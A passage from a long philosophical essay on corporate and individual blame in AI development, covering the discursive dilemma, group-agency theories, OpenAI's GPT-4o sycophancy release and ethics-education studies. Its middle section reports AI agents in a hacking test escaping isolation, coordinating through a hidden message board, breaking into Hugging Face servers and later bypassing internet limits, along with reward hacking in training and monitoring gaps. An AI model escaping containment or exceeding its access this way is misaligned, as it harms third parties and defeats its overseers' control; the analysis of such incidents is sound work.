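Each member is consistent. B trusts the tests but thinks the results are too poor for release. C finds the reported results good enough but does not trust the tests that produced them. The panel as a whole is inconsistent, because it accepts both conditions for release but rejects the release.

The panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and letting the conclusion follow. It then releases the model against the judgement of two of its three members. It can also vote only on the conclusion and hold the model back, but then it cannot give its reasons, because for each condition, a majority thinks the model met it.

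The conflict need not be rare. If each member answered each question by tossing a coin, it would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9 percent of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because real panel members read the same reports and agree more often than they would by chance. List and Pettit also proved in 2002 that any voting rule that accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way will sometimes produce inconsistent group judgments.

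To be consistent, an organisation must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. According to List and Pettit, this makes the group an agent with judgements of its own. It also shows how honest votes could lead to a harmful release. A, B and C all mean well, and making them kinder or more conscientious would not change the result unless it also changed their opinions.

An individualist can reply that somebody chose to vote on the conditions separately, and that somebody could have added a rule that two objections stop a release, whatever the reasons. B and C could also have protested once they saw where the votes were heading. These points are fair, and they put some of the responsibility back on individuals. But the people who chose separate votes may have left years ago, and may have had a good reason, such as making the panel explain its decisions. B could stop the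 release by pretending to distrust the tests, but if the procedure works only when members lie, that is weak evidence that they control it.

In both the GPT-4o update and the dilemma, approval of the parts was not a good reason to approve the whole. But OpenAI's trouble came from changes that interacted inside a model, whereas the panel's comes from the way it combines opinions. Neither of OpenAI's two explanations suggests that most of the reviewers opposed the release.

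### The objection that only people choose

Jan Narveson denies that any of this makes a company guilty. He wrote in 2002 that only individuals have moral agency and that nothing else "can literally be the bearer of full responsibility", though he allows that we may speak of a group's guilt as a metaphor. Manuel Velasquez made the related argument in 1983 that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with his or her own body, and that the only bodies in a company are those of its employees. On this view, "OpenAI released the update" means that some people typed commands after other people told them to.

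French replies that some statements are true only of groups, such as that they disbanded or passed an amendment, and that these are hard to explain in terms of individuals alone. This shows that groups can do things, but not that they can do wrong, since a storm can also do things without doing wrong.

Deborah Tollefsen offered a better reply in 2003. She argued that people's resentment and indignation towards organisations are really directed at the organisations, rather than at particular members, and that these feelings make sense because an organisation can respond to blame. It can hear a complaint, recognise that it is justified and answer it. OpenAI did roughly this in the week after the update, when it responded to its users, admitted a mistake and announced new rules. Narveson could say that individual employees wrote and approved the response. But they admitted that the company had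 been wrong, which none of them could have done in a private capacity.

Velasquez is right that a company cannot act without people, and most defenders of corporate blame agree. Raimo Tuomela, for one, holds that a group's intentions and actions depend entirely on those of the members who operate it. But a group's decision can still differ from its members' views. The panel's decision to release the model depends only on six votes on the two conditions, yet most members do not think it should be released.

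### Consciousness

Matthew Baddorf (2017) argues that companies are not suitable objects of blame because they have no minds. On his view, anything with a mind must be phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that thing, and companies are not. The argument has some force in the GPT-4o case. Individual employees may have felt awful that weekend, but OpenAI itself felt no additional guilt.

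Michael Bratman's account avoids the issue by explaining group intentions without a group mind. Two people share an intention, on his account, when each intends that they act together, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. OpenAI's staff probably shared an intention to release the update in this sense. But Bratman does not claim that people who share an intention form a further subject that could be guilty, so an individualist can accept his whole account.

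Kenneth Silver (2022) denies that blame requires a mind. He argues that a group need only be sensitive to reasons and able to act on them. How persuasive this is depends on what blame is for. If it is meant to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, blaming a company is pointless and Baddorf is right. But if blame is a demand for an explanation and a change of conduct, a company can meet that demand, and even pay a fine, without feeling anything.

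Baddorf could still insist that a demand of this second kind only resembles moral blame. That dispute is partly about the word "blame", but it also reflects a real difference, because most people think that a wrongdoer who feels no remorse has failed to understand something, and a company will never feel remorse.

### Whether the company controls what it does

Another objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that List and Pettit never explain how a group controls its actions. They replied that philosophers have not fully explained control in individuals either, and said they saw no special reason why groups should lack it. As the encyclopedia points out, this shows at most that group control and individual control are equally hard to explain. Someone who wants to blame a company still has to explain what the company's control consists of.

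List and Pettit distinguish a "programming" cause, which makes it likely that somebody will do a certain thing, from an "implementing" cause, which is the person's doing it. OpenAI's habit of trusting user trials over impressions made it likely that whoever had the final say in April 2025 would approve the update, and a particular person or group then approved it. On this account, both the company and the individuals can have control.

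That still leaves open whether a habit can be in control. Kendy Hess (2014) argues that an organisation acts freely when it acts from its own "actional springs", such as its aims and commitments, and through its own mechanism for responding to reasons. Silver defends a similar view without claiming that the group has mental states. On both views, the test is whether different reasons would have led to a different action.

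OpenAI's review in April 2025 passes this test in part. A failed safety evaluation would have blocked the release, and poor ratings in the user trial probably would have too. The testers' unease also counted as a reason, since the company considered it before setting it aside. But the procedure could not respond to a measurement of sycophancy, because nobody had included one. A person is ordinarily not to blame for failing to notice something he has no means of noticing. However, a company can choose which tests it runs, and OpenAI had its own written standard for what to look for.

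The weak point of the reply is Hess's phrase "its own". After the update went wrong, people at OpenAI rewrote the review process within days. If a few managers can do that whenever they like, the mechanism and the control seem to belong to them. The phrase "the company's own mechanism" is more natural for an organisation whose rules outlast many changes of management and are hard for managers to alter. Corporate control in Hess's sense is probably a matter of degree, and a young company with a powerful chief executive has less of it than an old bureaucracy.

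### A causal test for group agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define a group as an agent if treating its members' joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does. Philosophers usually decide whether a company is an agent by asking what an agent is, rather than by testing predictions. The paper is mainly about several AI systems that might unintentionally come to act as one, but the definition applies to any group, including a company.

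The method uses two causal models, a detailed one that includes every member as a separate decision-maker and a simpler one that replaces them with a single decision-maker. The simpler model is faithful to the detailed one if both predict the same outcomes for each permitted change to the members. If the simpler model is faithful and its decision-maker in each situation chooses whatever best serves some goal, the group is an agent with that goal.

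This definition is too broad on its own, because anything, even a rock, can be described as an agent whose goal makes every outcome equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They prove that, under certain technical assumptions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members all behave in the same fixed way whatever happens around them. A company of people who never adjusted to one another or to events would therefore not be a non-trivial agent.

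They also describe a group that pursues a goal none of its parts has. In a common machine learning design, one component, the critic, tries to predict the reward an action will bring, and another, the actor, tries to get a high prediction from the critic. Neither aims at the reward itself, but the pair, treated as a single decision-maker, chooses whatever brings the most reward. The analogy with a company is loose, but the example shows that a group can coherently have an aim that no member has.

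A simulation then compared voting procedures. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction was aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total pollution of all five countries, and a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers reduced some citizens' liking for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new result by treating each country as one decision-maker with a satisfaction formula of the same form. For comparison, they made a second prediction that assumed nothing would change.

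The single-agent model had 95 percent less error than the comparison under a procedure designed to make honest voting worthwhile, and about 89 percent less when each country adopted its median citizen's preference. It had 9 percent more error when one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone. The same citizens therefore formed something like an agent under the first two procedures but not the third, which supports French's emphasis on how a group makes its decisions.

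Applying the method to OpenAI would mean finding the goal that best predicts the company's releases. "Release what trial users prefer, if it passes the safety evaluations" predicts the GPT-4o decision, while "Follow the Model Spec" does not, since the Spec discouraged the behaviour that OpenAI released. But a single decision fits many goals, and an outsider cannot change the trial results to see what the company would have done. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a second observation, but the conditions were so different that it would be rash to infer much from the two decisions.

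Passing the test would not make a company guilty. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency, and one of their examples of an apparently unified group is a school of fish avoiding a predator. Narveson could accept the entire framework and still say that it identifies useful metaphors. But the framework does make it harder to defend the common claim that talk of a company's aims is empty, because a description that predicts what a company will do when circumstances change has some content.

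### What each side explains about the GPT-4o decision

Individualists have the better explanation of who is to blame for the final approval, and it needs no theory of group agents. Somebody knew that the testers were uneasy, had the power to delay the update, and gave more weight to the trial results. That is ordinarily enough to blame a person, and the only obstacle here is that OpenAI has not said who it was. The blame may be mild, because favourable trial results are a respectable reason to approve an update.

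The missing test is easier to explain as the company's fault. Some employees knew about emotional reliance, others knew what the Model Spec required, and others knew what the release tests covered. An individualist has to find a person who should have connected these facts. Perhaps there was one, such as a manager in charge of the release tests. If not, the individualist must say either that nobody was at fault or that each employee was slightly at fault for not doing somebody else's work. It seems more accurate to say that OpenAI had a standard and the means to check whether it was meeting it, but did not check. How much of that fault passes to its employees is a separate question.

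The way the training changes interacted does little to support either side. Nobody could be sure of the changes' combined effect until the model was complete. This kind of ignorance excuses companies as well as people, but it does not excuse releasing the finished model without testing it for sycophancy.

OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a release is a stronger point for the defenders of corporate blame. The promise still applied in September 2026, whether or not the people who had written it were still in their jobs. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, the company would have broken its word. An individualist could have criticised the executives then in office for a reckless decision, but not for breaking a promise, unless they had made it themselves.

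This does not answer Baddorf's objection, since a company that breaks promises but feels nothing may still be the wrong sort of thing to resent. But it does give the company a history of commitments that is not simply the history of its staff. Most of what people wanted from OpenAI in April 2025 was an explanation and a better procedure, which only the company could provide.

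## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: sharing out blame among many contributors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to. The attack followed two months of decisions by test designers, security staff and managers, most of whom seem to have known only part of what was going on. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o update had gone wrong fifteen months earlier after one review and one approval. It is hard to blame anyone for the attack, partly because so many people contributed and partly because software carried it out. Philosophers disagree about whether these are separate problems.

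### The attack and its discovery

Hugging Face stores models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. In this test, an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden code as proof.

OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the AI agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model. In its technical report, OpenAI admitted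 that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

The attack did not help the AI agents cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had produced them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

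Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alarm inside OpenAI's network led its staff to discover OpenAI's part in the break-in, which the company admitted on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) promised a review under the board's Safety and Security Committee.

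### Decisions before the attack

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that its products use to block hacking. It also let some AI agents reason for far longer than customers can. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Switching off the filters was defensible, because a test of a model's full abilities has to leave some protections off, but it left the test heavily dependent on isolation and monitoring.

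The AI agents were not fully isolated because they shared a service for installing software. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness, based on what it understood of the threat at the time.

The monitoring was also incomplete. OpenAI already used software on many training runs to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't use it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Training also contributed, because the research model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around obstacles in forbidden ways, and it did this more often as one of its training runs went on. OpenAI discovered this only when it later reviewed the records.

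Staff saw several warning signs. In late May one team noticed an AI agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that AI agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and AI agents got out again the next day.

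It is less clear whether staffing contributed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people in ethics and safety roles who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems. A shortage of experienced people could explain some of the missed warnings, but all four may have left after the warnings were missed.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe the whole period as a 64-day sequence of operational failures, ending on 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down a last copy of a related model. They think calling the AI agents "rogue" hides managers' decisions. Their timeline is unfair to the on-call staff in one respect, because it attaches the figure of 1,200 AI agents to the alarm of 27 June. METR counted those agents between 8 and 13 July, so the activity in June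 may have looked much less alarming.

Almost everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR and Redwood Research covered the AI agents' behaviour, but not the safeguards or the company's response, so the outside investigation is most detailed about the agents, which nobody can sensibly blame. OpenAI has not named the people who made the decisions. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions the company gave the agents.

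OpenAI conceded some fault. In its technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day, it changed "could" to "should". "Should" implies that somebody failed to do what they ought to have done, not only that an earlier response was possible.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI could act to prevent a repetition without first settling who was to blame. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused any research run in which its most capable models could execute code or use the internet, then reviewed the runs one by one.

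On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a longer interruption. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused the work because of the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

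Problems continued despite these measures, and in late September OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an AI agent that bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which AI agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

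The pauses are an example of forward-looking responsibility, and they were expensive. They are also evidence against the claim that nobody at OpenAI could control its AI agents. The company could stop the research model within days of deciding to, which makes the failure to stop the tests in June or early July harder to excuse.

### Thompson: many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which concerned decisions in government. He proposed examining each official's own contribution and excuses. He was dissatisfied with blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing, and with blaming the organisation as a whole, because its members did very different things.

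Ignorance is the obvious excuse at OpenAI, since the on-call staff in June may not have heard that a team had seen the message board in May. But for Thompson, ignorance excuses an official only if she was not at fault for it. She can be responsible without having foreseen the particular harm if she should have realised that something like it was likely.

By that standard, whoever approved the restart on 7 July has a weaker excuse than the on-call staff. AI agents in a hacking test had just taken over part of OpenAI's own network, so another break-out was likely. Even the target might not have been such a surprise, because OpenAI's investigation found that in May, AI agents in unrelated research had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials that they had found online. However, the responders had repaired every weakness they knew about, and the AI agents found a new one.

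Thompson's method works well when each person's lapse is big enough to notice, but less well when everybody is slightly careless. Suppose four people check a test before it runs, each of them misses a fault 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All four will miss the same fault once in 10,000 cases. If each checker instead relaxes because the others are there, and misses half the faults, all four will miss the same fault once in 16 cases, which is 625 times as often.

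No single checker's carelessness looks serious, because one lax checker alongside three careful ones raises the risk only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. But a checker's care still matters when her colleagues are careless. If the other three each miss half the faults, her care lowers the risk from 1 in 16 to 1 in 80, a much bigger improvement than she could make among careful colleagues. So one person's better motives help, but they leave the system far less safe than it was supposed to be.

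Real checks are rarely independent. If all four people rely on the same incomplete report, they will all miss a fault that the report leaves out, however careful they are. OpenAI had a similar problem, since the people who responded in July seem to have lacked information that others had seen in May. There is no evidence that staff were less careful because they relied on one another. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends overlapping and independent security controls, and the same advice applies to human reviewers.

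### Matthias: a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described a different obstacle in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways neither can predict, and Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not control. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

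The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who called the attack on Hugging Face "almost entirely self-directed". But in the same article, the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that switching off safeguards was a human decision, and that describing the AI agents as acting on their own somewhat reduces the pressure on the company.

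They could both be right, since a person can decide to release something that then acts without direction, as the owner of an aggressive dog does when he takes off the lead. For Matthias's argument to apply, OpenAI must also have been unable to predict this kind of behaviour. After the attack, OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a new test, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of trials. A tendency that appears in more than half of trials is predictable, at least to someone who thinks to test for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have since admitted that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

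### Three alternatives to the gap

Maximilian Kiener argued in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2025 that harms from AI leave an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people are responsible and the practical difficulty is how to deal with them all. The list of decisions at OpenAI fits his view. But abundance is easy to find if causal responsibility is enough. The creators of ExploitGym contributed to the attack by including tasks that were probably impossible, yet nobody would blame them for it. We therefore need to combine Kiener's view with something like Thompson's sorting of excuses to decide whom to blame.

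Joan Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the Gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two existing problems, depending on what kind of agency an AI system has. If the AI agents were merely tools, we face the problem of many hands, in which a large number of people each contributed a little. If they were more than tools, we have to ask whether a collective can be responsible.

We can test whether Matthias's gap reduces to the problem of many hands by imagining a researcher who builds, tests and monitors a model alone. If the model learns to do something she could not have predicted, nobody may be to blame, even though only one person was involved. So Matthias's gap seems to be a separate problem in principle. But this researcher would have seen the message board in May, the alarm in June and the takeover in July, and if she had then restarted the test with little more than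 repairs, we would certainly blame her. The people at OpenAI are protected from such blame mostly because their knowledge was divided, so Llorca Albareda's diagnosis fits this case better than Matthias's.

An article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* defends heightened individual responsibility as an alternative to blaming the collective. On this view, someone who works in a large group should meet a stricter standard because she is in a group. For example, an on-call engineer who knows that colleagues may have seen related signs would have a duty to ask them. This approach keeps blame on people who can change what they do. However, the stricter standard could fall on whoever happened to be on duty, instead of on those who decided how many people would be on duty and what they could see.

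### Responsibility voids

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees define a responsibility void as a case in which a group brings about an outcome for which no individual member is responsible. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she is capable of acting as a moral agent, her action was a cause of it (a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient to produce it), and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

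Suppose three managers vote on whether to stop a dangerous test. Stopping it takes two votes, and all three vote to continue. Any two of these votes were enough to continue the test, and each vote was a necessary part of such a pair. Each manager could also have voted to stop. On Braham and van Hees's account, all three are therefore responsible and there is no responsibility void, even though no manager could have changed the result alone.

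Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao use a stricter test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), on which a person is responsible only if she could have prevented the outcome herself. None of the three managers could have, so the test leaves a responsibility gap. Naumov and Tao prove that when people act in sequence and everyone can see all the earlier moves, a procedure avoids gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group's moves lead to one person who then decides alone. The result is more complicated when people cannot see all the earlier moves, as was the case at OpenAI.

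Braham and van Hees's test is the better guide to blame. If three guards each watch a burglar walk past when any two of them could have stopped him, it would be odd to excuse them all. But Naumov and Tao's result is useful for designing procedures, because it supports giving one identifiable person the power to stop a test. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such a person would be easy to hold responsible, but would not necessarily be better informed. On 5 July the leaders responsible for the response had authority but did not know what the team had seen in May.

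Voids are also relevant to the discursive dilemma that the three-member release panel faced. Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte showed in 2022 that the standard version of the dilemma produces no void if members are allowed to vote dishonestly, though some other procedures still do. Their proof doesn't settle the moral question of whether a lie should count as a reasonable alternative.

### How people divide blame between humans and AI

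Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for invented accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. If people reacted the same way to the Hugging Face attack, calling the software "rogue" would do little to protect OpenAI's staff from blame.

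Minjoo Joo (2024) found more support for Cools's worry. In three studies based on real misconduct involving AI, people blamed an AI system more when they thought of it as having a humanlike mind. They also blamed the company less, but only when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone involved, not when they rated each party separately.

This difference matters to the philosophical dispute because phrases like "sharing out blame" suggest that there is a fixed amount of it. But two people who push a car off a cliff together are not each half as guilty as someone who does it alone. Moral blame need not add up to a total, whereas compensation must, so it makes sense to ask what fraction of it OpenAI owes Hugging Face. Invented car accidents are very different from a break-in by hundreds of AI agents, though, and such studies show how people assign blame, not how they ought to.

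### An engineer, a manager, an executive and the company

OpenAI has named nobody, so it helps to imagine four parties: an engineer who advises on 27 June that the test can continue, a manager who approves the restart on 7 July, an executive who has decided which tests to monitor, and the company that employs all three. The table applies each view to them.

| View | Engineer | Manager | Executive | Company |
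|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap (Matthias) | Not to blame for an attack she could not predict | Not to blame, unless further break-outs were predictable | Not to blame for the attack itself | Not to blame, though it may owe compensation |
| Abundance (Kiener) | Responsible for her advice | Responsible for the restart | Responsible for the lack of monitoring | Responsible as well, without reducing anyone else's responsibility |
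| Many hands or collective agency (Llorca Albareda) | To blame for a little, given what she knew | To blame for more | To blame in part for dividing the information | To blame only if it counts as a responsible collective |
| Heightened individual responsibility | To blame if she did not ask what colleagues had seen | To blame for restarting before anyone understood the cause | To blame for leaving others unable to do their duty | Not to blame apart from its members |

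The manager is the easiest person to blame on every view except the first, and that view's excuse for her depends on a claim about predictability that the events of early July make doubtful. Her fault would be serious but not extreme, because she relied on repairs by competent people.

The engineer's case is harder to judge than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. On-call staff deal with many false alarms, much as Dennis Gioia dealt with reports of car fires at Ford, and she only gave advice. But if she knew about the sighting in May, she has little excuse.

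The executive was furthest from the attack but had the most control over whether anyone would notice it. OpenAI had monitoring software that it later judged very effective, but it chose to use it on other work that it considered riskier. That choice of priorities was probably a bad one, given that the tests involved highly capable models with their hacking safeguards removed.

If OpenAI is a group agent that can itself be to blame, the strongest charge against it is that it had no reliable way to combine the observations made in May, June and July. Defenders of individual responsibility will answer that designing such a procedure was some executive's job, and in a company as young as OpenAI they may be right. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires the on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer who let a test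 continue because the danger was unclear would now be breaking an explicit instruction.

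## Ethics codes, courses and impact statements: what the studies found

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to one kind of alarm. Universities and professional bodies write codes of ethics and teach ethics courses to guide decisions that no such rule covers, such as how seriously to take a tester's doubts.

An ethics course can change what a frontier lab releases only if someone learns from it, judges a case differently as a result, and then acts differently at work. That person's actions must then change the company's decision. Most evaluations stop at the first or second step, probably because it is easier to give students a questionnaire than to follow them into their jobs.

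### What students learn

Many computing departments now teach ethics in short modules inside technical courses, because a separate ethics course can make the subject look optional. In 2022, Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto evaluated two such modules on contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each student had to argue for an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. According to *Notes on : 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, the comparison group was students in a different course at the same level, which had no ethics modules.

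Students who took the modules became more interested in ethics and more confident that they could identify, raise and discuss ethical problems. But their confidence does not show that they would raise a concern in practice, and the students compared were in different courses, so they may have differed in other ways.

The benefit also seems to fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises a follow-up by the Toronto group, which found that students' scores dropped between terms until another module restored them. Taking several modules in one term made students no more confident than taking one. A third Toronto study, from 2024, examined whether the modules had helped students on work placements. Its abstract, in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, reports tentative evidence that they had, based partly on students'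 own accounts of what had helped them.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a position paper from November, recommends adding ethics to the most mathematical part of the computer science curriculum. It says the movement's "deepest claim" is that such teaching produces graduates who reason ethically about the systems they build. Its authors know of no one who has tested that claim for theory courses.

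Confidence can also come with beliefs that teachers did not intend. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed American computing students and professionals twice, collecting 474 usable responses and then 464. In the second survey, they asked whether respondents had ever completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. Those who had were more confident in their ability to deal with ethical problems and more inclined to believe that workplaces respond when employees raise them.

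They also agreed more often with certain statements about technology, for example that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how it was collected. Padiyath and colleagues call this attitude techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve any problem. Ethics courses were a little over half as strongly associated with techno-solutionism as with personal confidence.

The survey cannot show that the courses caused any of this, since confident people may be more likely to take them. The pattern is still a little worrying, because a graduate who expects managers to listen may be readier to speak but unprepared if they don't. Among 132 respondents who had met an ethical problem at work, those who were more confident and more trusting were more likely to say they had acted on it. Their confidence may have led them to act, or they may have become confident after acting and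 getting a good response.

### Judgements about test cases

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. The other half read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

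Everyone then responded to 11 short cases, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. Each case offered two possible actions and the option of being unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the cases, among either students or professionals.

One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) said they would write software of this kind, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it (38%).

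The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Cheating was about 5 percentage points more common with the code, but a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 points less common to 24 points more. Even if the code had stopped one developer in ten from cheating, the study could easily have missed it. The control group had also been told that the company was ethical, which made a benefit from the code harder to detect. And participants only reported what they would do, so they might act differently with a manager waiting for the software.

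Even so, the experiment is fairly good evidence that handing people a code has no large effect on their answers. McNamara and colleagues also found, by accident, a more promising result. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal at the end had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This fits Dennis Gioia's reaction to the burned Pinto, although students who follow the news may simply be more careful people.

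Earlier research on codes had given mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect. Susan Harrington's 1996 study of computer misuse found that a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more than codes, which had little effect. Denying responsibility is easy in a large organisation, where there is usually someone else to blame.

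Taking a course involves more than reading a code, and courses tend to be more effective. Researchers who pooled 66 studies of ethics instruction in the sciences, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants, found sizeable average benefits, which were larger in the most recent decade. In *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, Moreira, Teixeira and Leão also reached a positive conclusion overall, but they found that the ways researchers measured results were weak and varied greatly, and they called for more control groups and more studies of behaviour. By contrast, *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined results from 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on perceptions, awareness or behaviour.

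The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. A course that teaches students the rules on research data and then tests them on those rules will look effective even if their behavior doesn't change. The teaching may also differ, since scientists can learn specific procedures for consent or record-keeping, while business students often learn more general principles.

Training can even backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an attempt to discourage practices that distort scientific results but fall short of fraud. The results did not support the main hypothesis, and the intervention showed some tendency to make researchers rationalise what they did. The paper also cites evidence that training in responsible research sometimes leaves people overconfident about their own ethics. It suggests that reforming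 research institutions may work better than raising individual scientists' awareness. Chater and Loewenstein reached a similar conclusion about social policy.

### Investment advisers and their exam

Two studies of actual behaviour suggest that adults can learn ethics from instruction. Weak results like those above encourage the opposite view, that adults' characters have already formed and a course can only teach them what to say.

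American investment advisers have to pass an exam on both technical material and the rules and ethics of their work, including the duty to put a client's interests before their own. In 2010 the exam's designers moved some of the coverage from rules and ethics to technical material, so two advisers in the same office might have prepared for noticeably different exams. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used this change to study later misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

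The researchers compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version of the exam that covered more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

Comparing people within a workplace matters because some firms are more dishonest than others and may also have hired more people from before or after the 2010 change. But people who passed the older exam had generally entered the business earlier, so the result still depends on how well the researchers separated the exam's effect from those of age and experience. The study also cannot separate the effect of testing ethics from that of testing rules, because one section of the exam covered both.

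Kowaleski and colleagues nevertheless argue that the exam changed what advisers considered acceptable, as well as their knowledge of particular rules. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and find misconduct psychologically harder. The argument is plausible because advisers who had only memorised rules for an exam would probably forget many of them within a few years.

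Advisers who had taken the exam with more ethics were also more likely to leave firms that were having scandals, and such departures predicted future scandals. The people who leave may be the ones who would have objected to the next bad decision, so training could improve individual careers while making the worst firms worse. But regulators or clients could treat a run of departures as a warning.

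Much of the misconduct in finance is also easier to recognise than a bad release decision. An adviser who sells a retired client an unsuitable investment for the commission breaks a duty covered in the exam. The people who approved OpenAI's GPT-4o update had no comparably clear statement of their duties.

### A class on eating meat

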